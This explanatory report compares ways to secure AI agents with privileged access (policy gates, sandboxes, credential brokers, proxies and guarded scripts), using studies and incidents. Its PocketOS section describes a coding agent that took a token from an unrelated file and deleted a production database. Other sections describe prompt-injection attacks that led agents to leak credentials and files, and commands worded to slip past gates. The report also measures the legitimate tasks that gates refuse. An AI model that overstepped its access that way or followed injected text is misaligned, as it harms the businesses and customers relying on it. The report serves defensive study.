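Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested an arrangement much like the subscription company's, but on a Windows computer rather than a database. An agent proposes an action, such as deleting a file, either as a text command or as a typed request with named fields, like the one for the £40 credit. A policy gate allows the action, refuses it or asks for approval, and a separate program carries out whatever the gate allows. The agent can't write to the gate, its rules or its log.

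Jing wrote 313 test cases and fixed them before testing any version of the system:

| Kind of case | Number |
|---|---|
| Legitimate tasks | 54 |
| Openly dangerous operations | 74 |
| Dangerous operations worded to get past the gate | 122 |
| Altered, forged or reused approvals | 31 |
| Faults, such as a missing policy file | 32 |

The experiment compared eight variants of the system, from no protection to the full set. Its main result concerns the 122 disguised operations. Five of them could never have run, because the Windows command shell rejects them, so Jing calculated the rates from the other 117:

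| Protection | Harmful operations let through | Share of 117 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 98.3% |
| Text-matching gate | 51 | 43.6% |
| Full gate | 36 | 30.8% |
| Full gate and operating-system sandbox | 9 | 7.7% |

These rates are pessimistic in one respect. Jing counted an operation as let through whenever the gate required approval, assuming the agent might approve its own request. At the subscription company, a manager decides and would presumably refuse some requests.

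But the 7.7% covers only the disguised operations. For the same variant, Jing reports a false-allow rate of 23.0%, which matches 17 of the 74 openly dangerous operations. Some of these 17 may also have been requests for approval.

### The gate without the sandbox

In the sandbox, the operating system restricts which files a program can change. Adding the sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 operations that the full gate had let through. The gate often has to judge a command by its text, and the same deletion can be written in many ways. The sandbox acts later, when the operating system has worked out which file the command refers to, so the wording matters much less.

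A company that installed this gate without the sandbox should therefore expect a rate closer to 30.8% than 7.7%. Jing likewise warns that a single figure for the whole system would attribute the operating system's effect to the gate.

Typed requests should reduce the problem. A variant that accepted only typed requests let through 4 of 18 harmful operations (22.2%). However, 18 cases are too few to rank it against the other variants, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 9% to 45%.

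At the subscription company, the limited rights of `billing_writer` serve the same purpose as the sandbox. If a bug in the request check let a cancellation through, the database would still refuse it. Those rights wouldn't stop a credit to the wrong account, though, because the role has to be able to write credits.

The 7.7% is also partly a prediction. Jing calculated it from a model of how the sandbox behaves, then ran 94 of the disguised operations in the real one. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, 5 took effect, or 7.6%. The two rates are close, but the model had predicted that a different five of the 94 would take effect. One of the operations that took effect deleted a file outside the permitted area without any warning. The sandbox controlled deletions less strictly than other changes, which the model didn't account for.

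A second test gives better evidence that the sandbox helps. Jing ran the same operations with the sandbox on and off and obtained 88 valid pairs. In 45 pairs, the operation ran without the sandbox and failed with it, and the reverse never happened.

### Legitimate tasks refused

The full system wrongly refused 6 of the 54 legitimate tasks, or 11.1%. Jing's first count was 11, but five of those tasks only read files, and the model of the sandbox had misclassified the reads as changes. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 22%.

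The gate refused none of the 54. The refusals happened because the gate allowed changes in the agent's workspace and in the temporary folder, while the sandbox allowed them only in the folder where the session was running. The company would have the same problem if its script accepted credits up to £50 but a rule in the database rejected anything over £40.

### Rules given only in the prompt

Jing also tested three models with no gate, instructing each to seek approval before any dangerous action. Each model judged 150 of the cases five times, and 59 of those cases were disguised operations. Going by each model's majority answer, Claude Opus 5 let through 53 of the 59 (89.8%), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 56 (94.9%) and GPT-6 Astra all 59.

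These rates again count a request for approval as letting the operation through, which makes a large difference here. GPT-6 Astra never refused, but it asked for approval in about a third of its answers. If a person had reviewed those requests, fewer operations would have gone ahead. The rates therefore measure how often the models did not refuse, not how often they would have acted without asking.

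The models were also inconsistent. Even with the setting that should make answers most repeatable, a model's five answers to the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model.

Jing cautions against comparing these rates directly with the 7.7%, because the samples differ and each model had five attempts at a case while the gate had one. The gap is probably too wide for the unequal samples to explain. On legitimate tasks the models did better than the full system, failing to carry out at most 1 of 30.

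### Altered approvals and lost log records

In Jing's first version, an approval covered the description of an action but not the file that would run. Adding a check of the file's contents just before execution raised the share of blocked cases from 61.3% (19 of 31) to 90.3% (28 of 31). The company's script does something similar when it recomputes an approval digest. In a separate test with real files, two of seven altered actions deleted a decoy before this check was added, and none did afterwards. Making each approval valid for a single use raised the share of replays blocked from 77.8% to 100%.

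The log was complete when the cases ran one at a time. When two programs wrote to it at once, 9.66% of the records disappeared, and with eight programs, 31.32% did. Jing added a lock so that only one program could write at a time. This ended the losses in every test but made each write about 4.5 times slower. The company's log is a database table, and databases are built to handle simultaneous inserts.

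Searching the log also became slower as it grew. At 50,000 lines, finding a recent approval took 164 milliseconds because the program read the whole file. Searching from the end cut this to under one millisecond. An index on the company's `approvals` table would serve the same purpose.

Jing found four defects in the system by running the tests and none by reviewing the design. One was a programming error that made two kinds of typed request fail every time. The gate treated these failures as refusals, so counting only blocked attacks would have made the error look like a safety improvement.

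All these results come from one Windows machine and one author, Jing, who built the system and wrote the test cases. The paper is a preprint submitted for publication. The percentages depend on which attacks Jing chose to include, so they don't measure how likely a real attack is to succeed. The comparisons between variants are more reliable, because those variants were tested on the same operations.

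### A broker in 160 lines

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, tested a broker for agents that hand tasks to other agents. Each agent holds a token that lists what it may do. When an agent passes part of its task to a second agent, the broker issues a new token that can't grant any right the first agent lacks. The new token expires soon and works only for the second agent. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token without consulting a model. The whole program is about 160 lines of Python.

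The experiment compared the broker with a default set-up, in which all the agents share one broad credential and the model decides what is allowed. It tried four attacks:

- confusing an agent that has legitimate authority
- replaying a stolen token
- using injected text to gain wider permissions
- taking over a second agent

All four attacks succeeded against the default set-up, and none succeeded against the broker. The broker also resisted 11 attacks on its own design, such as removing a restriction from a token, and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. The forgery test mainly confirms that the code checks signatures, because guessing a valid cryptographic signature practically never works.

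In 2,000 random scenarios, an attacker who controlled the second agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions with the broker and all 8,100 without it. The size of the gap follows from the design and the invented environment, since an agent can reach only the actions listed in its token. In a real company, the gap would depend on how narrowly someone wrote the tokens. Even a token that permitted only a credit to account 4182 would let the support agent pay the account's owner money they weren't owed.

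A decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop and issuing a token took about 5.4, while a model call takes hundreds of milliseconds or more. The main burden is running the broker and the system that identifies each agent. The broker relies heavily on that identification system. As Dantuluri and Sundi expected, an attacker who could pass as the victim's agent could use the token stolen from it.

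The tests didn't use a language model or measure how much legitimate work the broker would refuse. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they haven't released the broker's code. The results are good evidence that the logic of the checks is sound, but they don't show how well a real agent could work under those checks.

### Rules about where information came from

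*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a framework that tracks how information moves between tools, databases and agents while the agents work. It labels each tool by what it does, how sensitive that action is and whether its output is trustworthy. Its rules forbid certain paths. One rule blocks any moderately or highly sensitive change after an agent reads unfiltered outside text.

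The main security test used AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while some of the material they read contains injected instructions. Attacks succeeded in 39.14% of cases against an unprotected agent and in none against SEAgent. All attacks against SEAgent also failed on InjecAgent, a similar benchmark.

The researchers measured usefulness on a different benchmark, the 214 tasks of API-Bank. The share of correct tool calls fell from 72.97% to 68.29% overall, and from 74.39% to 50.00% on tasks that needed two tools. For one-tool tasks, the average time rose from 1.83 to 5.79 seconds, and the agent used about a third more tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. Most of this overhead came from using a model to choose which earlier messages the agent sees. The overhead should matter less in long conversations.

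In another version of the same benchmark, SEAgent blocked only two legitimate tasks. In both, the agent had consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trustworthy. The subscription company can't label customers' tickets that way, because they are unfiltered text from outside. Every credit is a sensitive change that the agent makes after reading a ticket, so SEAgent's rule would probably refuse all of the agent's credits, including the £40 for account 4182. The company could change the rule so that SEAgent asked a person instead of refusing, but then someone would have to approve every credit.

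SEAgent also allows any action that matches none of its rules, contrary to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. In a test with several agents, SEAgent completed slightly more tasks than an unprotected system, but the researchers had switched off its rules because the tools were simulated. They tested only one case of a confused deputy, in which a web-browsing agent asked another agent to unlock a front door and SEAgent blocked the request.

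### Protection against lost usefulness

Several other groups have measured both protection and lost usefulness. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a list of permitted tool calls and arguments for each task, and an ordinary program checks every call against the list. The model can propose changes as the task develops, and a logic solver checks whether each one would permit anything new. Changes that narrow the list take effect immediately, while changes that widen it need approval. On AgentDojo, only 6% of the changes needed approval.

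In their main test, the researchers automatically approved every wider list to imitate a careless user, and attacks still succeeded in only 1.0% of cases. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining successes there used harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones. The researchers excluded two of AgentDojo's attack tasks as unrealistic and corrected the scoring of a third by hand.

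Most of the Progent tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. With Claude Sonnet 4, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded without any protection, and Progent reduced this to 0.5%. Outside rules may therefore prevent fewer attacks on newer models, although in this test they still stopped most of the attacks that would have succeeded.

*Bounded Agents* tests rules about combinations of actions. For example, an agent may read confidential files or send email outside the company, but not both in one session. The experiment inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, so the result didn't depend on whether the model would have resisted. Of 609 such calls, 18 succeeded.

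*NOMOS* (2026) describes a way to turn written policies into rules for tool calls, and *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tests a system that enforces policies on agents' programs. In the second study's attack test, the researchers replaced an agent's whole prompt with any injected text it received, which is harsher than most real attacks. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tests a gateway that runs on a separate machine and checks the caller and arguments of each call.

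| Study | Attacks that succeeded, without and with rules | Legitimate work completed |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 39.9% and 1.0% | About the same |
| Ji and colleagues | 39.1% and 0% | 4.7 points lower, on another benchmark |
| *NOMOS* | 46.5% and 0% | 8.3 points lower |
| *Bounded Agents* | No overall figure without rules; 3.0% with them | 8.6 to 13.9 points lower |
| Kodathala | 0% and 0% | 20 points lower |
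| *Language-Based Agent Control* | 42% and 0% | 23 points lower, during attacks |

The studies used different models, tasks and attacks, so the rows can't be ranked against each other. *Bounded Agents* compared its own system with Progent on the same model. Both stopped every attack in that comparison, and their usefulness differed by only 1.6 points.

The losses mostly come from rules that block legitimate actions their writers didn't foresee. In Kodathala's test, the gateway allowed payments only to known recipients, so it blocked a genuine first payment to a new one. Both models had already resisted all 20 attacks without the gateway, although they had attempted some harmful calls. For one of them, the gateway only reduced usefulness. In *Bounded Agents*, the loss was 13.9 points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and 8.6 points when a simulated person approved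 them.

*NOMOS* also compares its rules with weaker defences on the same tasks. Marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request left attack success at 36.5% and 31.9%. Removing tools that a task didn't seem to need reduced it to 11.8%, but lowered usefulness by 20.8 points because the filter sometimes removed a tool the agent needed. Checking each call separately gave better protection and blocked less legitimate work.

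A zero in the table sometimes follows from the test's design. In a separate experiment with 15 models, Kodathala's gateway stopped every attack, but its rules denied the caller exactly the tools that each attack needed. Kodathala acknowledges this and argues that the useful result is the gateway's consistency, since the fully tested models refused anywhere from 38% to 100% of the attacks on their own. In another of his tests, an agent that kept its built-in tools for files and web access used those and never contacted the gateway.

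### Harmful requests that satisfy every rule

The largest gap in this evidence concerns harmful actions that the rules permit. *Bounded Agents* comes closest to measuring how often these succeed. In 510 of InjecAgent's cases, the attacker wants the agent to do direct harm instead of stealing data. With the complete set of rules in place, 60.4% of these attacks still succeeded, because each needed only one permitted action with harmful details, and the system doesn't check details such as the recipient of a payment. This result shows how much protection depends on checking those details, but it doesn't estimate how often the company's script would fail, because the company's request check does cover them.

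Of the 18 attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo, 14 were the same kind of action as the user's task. Most of them created a calendar event when the task also allowed the agent to write to the calendar. Ji and colleagues demonstrated a similar failure in CaMeL, a system that fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted text. A homeowner asked the agent to let in her daughter, whose identity number was in a message. An attacker had added another number to the message, and the agent gave the attacker access while following its plan exactly. The harmful comment in GitLost also passed every request check.

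Suppose, as a harder case, that the customer behind ticket 9917 invents an outage and asks for £40. The agent copies the account number correctly, the amount is below the limit and the ticket matches the account. Nobody has injected an instruction, so a test for injected instructions wouldn't count the credit as an attack. The benchmarks also count every successful attack equally, whether the loss is £40 or £40,000.

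The studies also report no results from brokers in everyday use. Their systems check each action as the agent attempts it, so the results don't cover a script that collects requests every minute. Most of the studies tested only existing attacks or ones the researchers designed. An attacker with more time could spread an attack over several sessions. *Bounded Agents* includes such a test, and the attack succeeds because the system keeps no record of earlier actions after a session ends. The company's daily count of credits doesn't have this weakness, since it stays in the database.

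The company could measure part of the gap itself. It could take old tickets for which staff later established whether a credit was due, add some with injected instructions, and run the agent and the script on a copy of the database. It would then count the undeserved credits, their total value and the deserved credits that the script refused. The sample would have to be large, because even if the script paid no credits on 300 tickets that didn't merit one, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%.

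## Comparison with giving the agent credentials

A guarded script takes work to build, makes customers wait and refuses some legitimate requests. Giving the agent credentials avoids most of these drawbacks, and there are now safer ways to do it than putting a password in the agent's configuration.

To compare them, suppose an outside billing service holds the subscription company's balances and accepts requests over the web. The company could let its support agent issue credits in four ways:

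| Arrangement | What the agent holds | Who sends the credit to the billing service |
|---|---|---|
| Standing key | A key that works until someone cancels it | The agent |
| Short-lived token | A token that expires within minutes and permits only some calls | The agent |
| Credential-injecting proxy | A placeholder | The agent, through a proxy that adds the real key |
| Guarded script | A login that can only file requests | The script |

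In the first three, the agent writes the call that changes the balance, and the call succeeds if the key allows it. In the fourth, the script writes that call using values it has checked.

### Standing keys and short-lived tokens

With a standing key, the program around the model reads the key from a file or an environment variable and sends it with every call. This takes minutes to set up, but the key is easy to leak. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. In 24 of 25 attempts, the agent read the employee's cloud keys and sent them to an outside address. The instruction came from the agent's own user, so defences that look for third-party instructions had nothing to detect.

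In *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, Hartman (2026) sets out three models for keeping long-lived keys away from agents. Hartman submitted it individually as an internet draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. It is not an agreed standard and was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Its broker manages credentials but leaves the agent to carry out the action, so it does less than the subscription company's broker.

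Hartman's preferred model, Model B, uses short-lived tokens:

1. The agent sends a signed request naming the service, the action, the resource and the time it needs.
2. A policy component checks the agent's identity and compares the request with its rules. It can approve the request, narrow it, refuse it or send it to a person.
3. If it approves, a separate delivery component uses the company's long-lived key to obtain a temporary token from the service.
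4. The agent calls the service directly until the token expires, which in Hartman's example happens after 60 seconds.

The policy component alone decides who gets a key, and it leaves handling the keys to the delivery component. The large cloud providers and GitHub already issue temporary tokens, so the company wouldn't have to invent the third step for those services.

The service that issues a token determines how narrow it can be. In Hartman's example, an agent asks to post one message in one channel of the chat service Slack. If the service can only issue tokens for posting in general, the agent can post anything anywhere for a minute, even if the policy component approved only that message. Some services can't narrow access at all. Datta (2026), in *Railway's security incident*, notes that a login for the hosted database Prisma Postgres can't be restricted to certain tables or made read-only.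 A July 2026 draft by Sweeney proposes tokens tied to specific operations and resources, but it leaves existing authorisation servers unchanged, so something would still have to enforce those limits at or in front of each service.

A thief could copy a temporary token and use it before it expires. To prevent this, Hartman has the agent create a pair of cryptographic keys and ties the token to them. The agent signs every call with its private key, and the service rejects a token that arrives without a valid signature. This stops a thief who has only the token, but not a misled agent, which has both the token and the private key.

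The draft is less careful about human approvers. Hartman forbids the policy component to consider the agent's stated reason, since an attacker could write it, and claims that this removes the risk entirely. But when a request goes to a person, that person still sees the agent's reason. The simulated approvers that Kodathala and colleagues tested did much worse when they relied on the agent's description.

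For services that offer only long-lived keys, Hartman describes a fallback, Model C. The agent gets the real key, and the delivery component schedules the key's cancellation for the end of the task. If the cancellation fails, the agent keeps a standing key. Hartman advises against this model for anything new.

### Proxies that add the key

Model A is the credential-injecting proxy. The agent sends its request without a real key, and a proxy outside the agent's environment checks the agent's identity, adds the key and forwards the request. The service doesn't need to support temporary tokens, so in principle a proxy can also protect a service like Prisma's, if the proxy understands how clients log in. Hartman considers this the strongest isolation of the three models but recommends it mainly as a fallback, because every call takes an extra hop and fails if the proxy is down. Hartman also says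 Model B has no single point of failure. That seems generous, since an agent whose tokens last 60 seconds has to stop about a minute after the delivery component fails.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code recommends the proxy pattern for deployments that need extra security, and several companies have built one. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains the version in Docker Sandboxes, which run coding agents in isolation on a developer's computer. The developer stores a key in the computer's password store, outside the sandbox. Inside the sandbox, the agent sees a fixed placeholder such as `proxy-managed`. When the agent sends an encrypted web request to a domain listed for that key, the proxy writes the real key into the request's header and passes the request on. It doesn't add the key to requests for other domains.

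Docker handles keys for SSH, the remote login protocol, in a similar way. A program in the sandbox can request signatures from the developer's computer but can't copy the private key, much as the unprivileged part of OpenSSH can request signatures from the monitor.

The isolation has some gaps. A service may repeat the key in an error message, so for one type of stored secret Docker's proxy searches the response and masks any copy it recognises. Docker says this can't guarantee secrecy, because a service could split the secret across several fields. A developer can also have the proxy fetch a key when needed by running a command outside the sandbox. Docker warns developers to keep that command's files where the sandbox can't write to them, because otherwise the agent could change a program that runs with the developer's rights.

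The proxy chooses a key based on the domain and doesn't check what the agent does there. For GitHub, Docker's example takes the token from the developer's command-line login. The agent can then do whatever that token allows, and GitHub's logs will presumably attribute the agent's actions to the developer.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database on 24 April 2026.

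The founder, Jer Crane, published a long account, and Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reproduces much of it. The agent was working on a routine task when it found that a credential didn't match. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume (a unit of disk storage) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It looked for a token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

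Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of the company's services. But it allowed every operation in Railway's programming interface (API), including deleting volumes. The agent deleted the volume with a single API call, which required no confirmation, and nine seconds later the database was gone. The volume's backups seemed to be gone too, because Railway stored them in the same volume.

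The deletion happened on a Friday, and the next morning people arrived to collect rental cars from some PocketOS customers that had no record of who they were. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* describes how he restored a three-month-old backup and helped customers rebuild later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

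When Crane asked the agent to explain, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, the copy of the system used for testing, and hadn't checked. It also quoted an instruction never to guess and a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. A model's later account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it, though many headlines called this one a confession. The git rule didn't strictly cover the deletion, because the agent deleted the volume through a hosting company's API, not with git. The instruction never to guess did apply, but it didn't stop the agent from deleting the volume.

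Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The request carried a valid token, so the API treated it like a request from any deployment script. Railway's dashboard delayed the same kind of deletion by 48 hours, during which a user could undo it, but the API deleted immediately. The backups looked unavailable because the deletion also removed their entries from the dashboard, but Railway keeps separate copies elsewhere in case of disasters. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to API deletions and also delayed the deletion of backups.

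Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be limited. Crane wrote that they couldn't, so each one was "effectively root", meaning it had unlimited rights. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but Crane's token covered his whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice clear and that the easiest path gave too much access.

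Both could be largely right. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens that are limited in where they work, but the only limits he mentions on which operations are allowed are permissions for outside apps that act for a user. If Crane needed to manage domains in production, even a token for that one environment might have let the agent delete the production volume.

### Which arrangement would have saved the database

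PocketOS had unintentionally given the agent a standing key. Crane had stored the token in a file for another purpose, and the agent could read that file. A standing key limited to staging would have prevented the loss only if the agent couldn't find a broader one.

Short-lived tokens would probably have prevented the deletion of the production volume. The token for managing domains would have expired soon after that job was finished, so it would no longer have worked when the agent found it. The agent could then have requested a new token to delete a staging volume. If the issuer could get a token from Railway that was limited to staging, Railway would have rejected the call to delete the production volume. If the new token covered the whole account, the call would have succeeded, as it did with the old one.

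A credential-injecting proxy might not have prevented the deletion. The agent couldn't have found a real token on disk, but a proxy that matches keys to domains would have added Railway's key to the deletion call. A rule that distinguished between addresses within Railway's API wouldn't have helped either, because the API uses GraphQL, a query language in which clients send different operations to the same address and name the operation in the body of the request. To allow domain changes and block deletions, the proxy would have had to read and parse the body of every request.

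A guarded script for managing domains would have prevented the loss, because the agent could have used it only to add or remove a domain, not to delete a volume. If PocketOS had also wanted its agent to delete old staging volumes, the script would have made the check the agent skipped, looking up which environments used the volume before deleting it.

A well-written script would not have saved PocketOS's database if the old token had stayed on the agent's machine, because the agent would have used the token to bypass it. Hartman lists this as a separate threat, broker bypass, and includes keys left in configuration files among its causes. Abdelwahab claims that an agent can't go rogue when it uses Railway's own server for agents, which offers only predefined tools. That claim is too strong, because a forgotten token still works outside that server.

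Railway's new deletion delay works whether the agent holds credentials or goes through a guarded script. With the delay, PocketOS might still have lost service for a while, but it could have undone the deletion within 48 hours without waiting for Railway to recover the data. Not every target system can offer this. For example, a customer may spend a credit before anyone tries to reverse it.

### 500 credits of £200

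Now suppose a hostile ticket leads the support agent to credit 500 accounts with £200 each, for a total of £100,000.

With a standing key, the agent makes 500 calls and the billing service accepts them all, because the key allows credits. At two calls a second, this takes a little over four minutes.

A short-lived token that only allows issuing credits would stop the agent from cancelling subscriptions, but it would allow all of these calls because each one issues a credit. If the token lasts five minutes, the agent can issue the full £100,000 before it expires. If it lasts 60 seconds, the agent can issue 120 credits, worth £24,000, before it needs another token, and can reach £100,000 by requesting a new one four times unless the policy component detects a problem.

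The proxy adds the key to all 500 calls, which go to the right domain. It works as intended and the agent never sees the key, but the company still loses £100,000.

The guarded script refuses every request, because each is above £50 and no manager has approved it. If the agent requests £50 each time instead, the script pays 20 requests and stops, which limits the loss to £1,000 a day.

| Arrangement | 500 credits of £200 | 500 credits of £50 |
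|---|---|---|
| Standing key | £100,000 | £25,000 |
| Short-lived token, renewed on request | £100,000 | £25,000 |
| Credential-injecting proxy | £100,000 | £25,000 |
| Guarded script | £0 | £1,000 a day |

The comparison assumes that the rules in the first three arrangements restrict only the type of call, as they often do, but a company could write stricter ones. If the billing service can issue a token for a single credit of up to £50 to account 4182, an agent with only this token can cost the company at most £50, less than the script's daily limit allows. But this protection depends on how the account is chosen. If the issuer accepts any account the agent requests, the agent can ask for 500 tokens, and the total loss is no longer limited to £50.

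The company could also program the proxy to read the amount in each call and reject anything above £50. The agent could still send 500 credits of £50 and cost the company £25,000, because each one passes on its own. To cap the total at £1,000, the proxy would have to count credits across calls in a record that the agent can't change, and handle simultaneous calls correctly. To catch a credit to the wrong account, it would have to look up the ticket. The proxy would then contain the same kind of request check as a guarded script, and the company would have to test it just as thoroughly.

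### Theft, leaks, delay and effort

The size of a loss is only part of the comparison:

| | Standing key | Short-lived token | Credential-injecting proxy | Guarded script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the key | A thief can use it from anywhere until someone cancels it | It works for minutes, or not at all without the agent's private key | The agent has no real key to lose | A thief can only file requests |
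| Misuse without theft | Anything the key allows | Anything the token allows, until it expires | Anything the key allows at the listed domains | Only what the request check accepts |
| Leaks through permitted reads | Possible | Possible, within what the token can read | Possible | Possible, since the script controls only changes |
| Attribution | The service's log shows a key that several agents may share | The issuer's log links each token to an agent | The proxy's log can link each call to an agent | The request row links each change to an agent and a ticket |
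| Delay | None | One extra exchange per token | An extra hop on every call | Up to a minute, or longer if a person must approve |
| Engineering effort | Minutes | An issuer, an identity for each agent and a service with narrow tokens | A proxy and network rules that force traffic through it | Code and tests for each operation |
| Unforeseen tasks | They work if the key allows them | They need a new token and perhaps a new rule | They work if the key and the domain allow them | They fail until a developer adds an operation |

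No arrangement reliably stops leaks through permitted reads. In GitLost, Noma demonstrated a leak that needed only a read allowed by the agent's token and a comment allowed by the workflow. A proxy can limit where data goes, but a list of permitted domains may let out more than its author expects. Anthropic received a report that a malicious file had led Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, to upload other files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service. The proxy allowed the upload because the agent has to contact that service to work. Anthropic concluded that permitting a domain means permitting every function available there. Its repaired proxy accepts only requests that carry the session's own token, so the attacker's key no longer works.

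A proxy that replaces the caller's key with the company's own, as Docker's does for the services it manages, should also block that route, because the files would go to the company's account instead of the attacker's. The agent could still leak data to any place that both the company and the attacker can read, such as a public repository.

Tracing an action to a particular agent depends on giving each agent its own identity. If the company ran ten support agents behind one proxy, the billing service would receive the same key for all of them. Infisical, which makes software for managing secrets, has each agent log in to its proxy separately. The proxy regularly rechecks each agent's access and blocks it if it can't confirm that the agent still has permission. The guarded script has a similar weakness because the billing service receives every credit from the script, so an investigator needs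 the company's own log to find the agent and the ticket.

Hartman's design has a target of under 10 milliseconds for automatically approving a token, though this has not been measured. The scheduled script is much slower, taking 30 seconds on average to reach a request, so a company that needs quicker answers would build the immediate version.

The best argument against the script is that it handles unforeseen tasks poorly. Hartman points out that an agent may need to write in a chat channel for one task and administer a code repository for the next, so nobody can settle its permissions in advance. A standing key covers such changes because it allows far more than any one task needs. A script rejects a new kind of request until someone writes and tests an operation for it. Existing rules can also be too strict. In Jing's experiment, the full system refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks.

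### When to give the agent a key

Direct credentials make sense where the agent can't destroy anything of value. A coding agent might need a database to test its work, so the company could create one with made-up customer records, give the agent full control of it and delete it an hour later. Making the agent request each change would slow it down without protecting anything. Anthropic similarly runs code for its chat product in containers that last for one session and can't reach the user's own files.

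But the environment must actually be disposable. PocketOS's agent was working in staging, but it could reach a token that worked in production. Before giving an agent a key, a company should check that the key works only in that environment and that the agent's machine holds no other keys.

Exploratory work is another good case for giving the agent credentials. An engineer who asks an agent to find out why invoices are late can't list in advance the queries it will need. A guarded script suits this work badly because it would have to interpret arbitrary queries. With a read-only login to a copy of the billing data that leaves out customers' names, the agent can base each query on what it has already found. It shouldn't be able to publish what it reads.

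Some target systems already enforce limits as fine as any script could. The subscription company relies on such limits for the role `support_agent`, which is a direct credential with a standing password. It is safe to give the agent this credential because PostgreSQL only lets the role insert rows into one table. A company should look for such limits before writing a script, since the makers of a widely used database have probably tested their access control more thoroughly than the company will test its script.

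Anthropic's experience supports both halves of this. In its products, the widely used isolation software held up, but the proxy Anthropic wrote itself failed. A year before writing its account, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. It now grants that access routinely and reports that its developers are more productive. Anthropic sells the agent, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but a company that brokers every action does give up useful work.

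These arguments mostly don't apply to customers' balances. The balances are real, the task is repetitive, its actions are easy to list in advance, and few billing services are likely to record that ticket 9917 belongs to account 4182.

### A target worth attacking

Keys taken away from agents have to be stored somewhere else. If one proxy holds the keys for every agent in a company, anyone who breaks into it can use them all. Hartman rates a takeover of the delivery component as critical and accepts that some of the risk will remain, because the component must briefly hold the real key in memory while it obtains a token.

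Attackers have already targeted such programs. LiteLLM is a proxy that thousands of companies use to send requests to different AI providers, and it holds the keys for all of those providers. In March 2026, attackers added code that stole credentials to its published packages. Hartman relays an estimate that the wider campaign took more than 300 gigabytes of compressed credentials and affected about 500,000 corporate identities.

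Six months after the PocketOS deletion, an attack on Railway provided another example of a concentrated target. Railway isn't a broker for agents, but it stores secrets for its customers' programs. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes how, on 20 October, an attacker broke out of the isolation around a software build and took a credential from the machine running it. Railway meant that credential only for completing builds, but an internal scheduling system accepted it and let the attacker read other builds' records, some of which contained secrets.

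Railway noticed after six and a half hours and replaced the credential three and a half hours after that. By then, the attacker had copied the company's internal source code, which made it easier to find other ways in. Before Railway shut them out the next day, the attacker decrypted secrets from at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Cooper and colleagues believe the target was keys for AI providers. eSecurity Planet's *Railway Breach Leads to $740,000 in Fraudulent AI Charges* (2026) reports the charges the thieves ran up with the stolen keys.

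Like PocketOS's domain token, the build credential was issued for one purpose but also worked for others. Railway's engineers missed this fault in their own systems. A company that builds a broker could make the same mistake, so it should test each of the broker's credentials against services that ought to reject it.

A guarded script for credits is a smaller target than a general proxy. It holds one key, and if that key can only issue credits, a thief can't use it to read email or deploy code. The thief could still issue any number of credits, because the £50 limit is in the script and the key works without it. If the billing service supports daily limits on keys, the company should set one too. Each further operation should get its own script and key, because adding more keys to one script turns it into a proxy like LiteLLM.

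A broker can also break. If the script stops, no customer gets a credit, and somebody will be tempted to give the agent a key until the script works again. Hartman counts this pressure as a threat. The draft therefore includes an emergency procedure that requires two people, expires after 30 minutes by default, keeps logging on and is followed by a review. For the subscription company, letting staff issue urgent credits by hand would be enough.

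### Combining the arrangements

A company can use different arrangements for different parts of its agent's work. The support agent uses a language model, reads tickets and accounts, and asks for credits, and each of these carries a different risk.

A proxy suits the language model key because the agent uses the key constantly, requests don't need individual approval, and the main danger is theft, as in Microsoft's test of Claude Code GitHub Action. If a proxy had held the key outside the agent's environment in that test, the agent's file-reading tool would have found only a placeholder. The company should also set a spending limit on the key, because a misled agent can still run up charges through the proxy.

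For reading, a short-lived token works well if the help desk and the billing service can issue one limited to a single customer. The program that starts the run for ticket 9917, not the agent, would choose account 4182 and obtain the token, so a hostile ticket couldn't get the agent to use the token to read other customers' records.

Credits go through the guarded script, which can call the billing service with its own short-lived token. The script requests the token only after a credit passes all its checks, so an attacker who breaks into it between runs finds no usable billing token in its memory. The attacker could still request one by taking over the script's identity.

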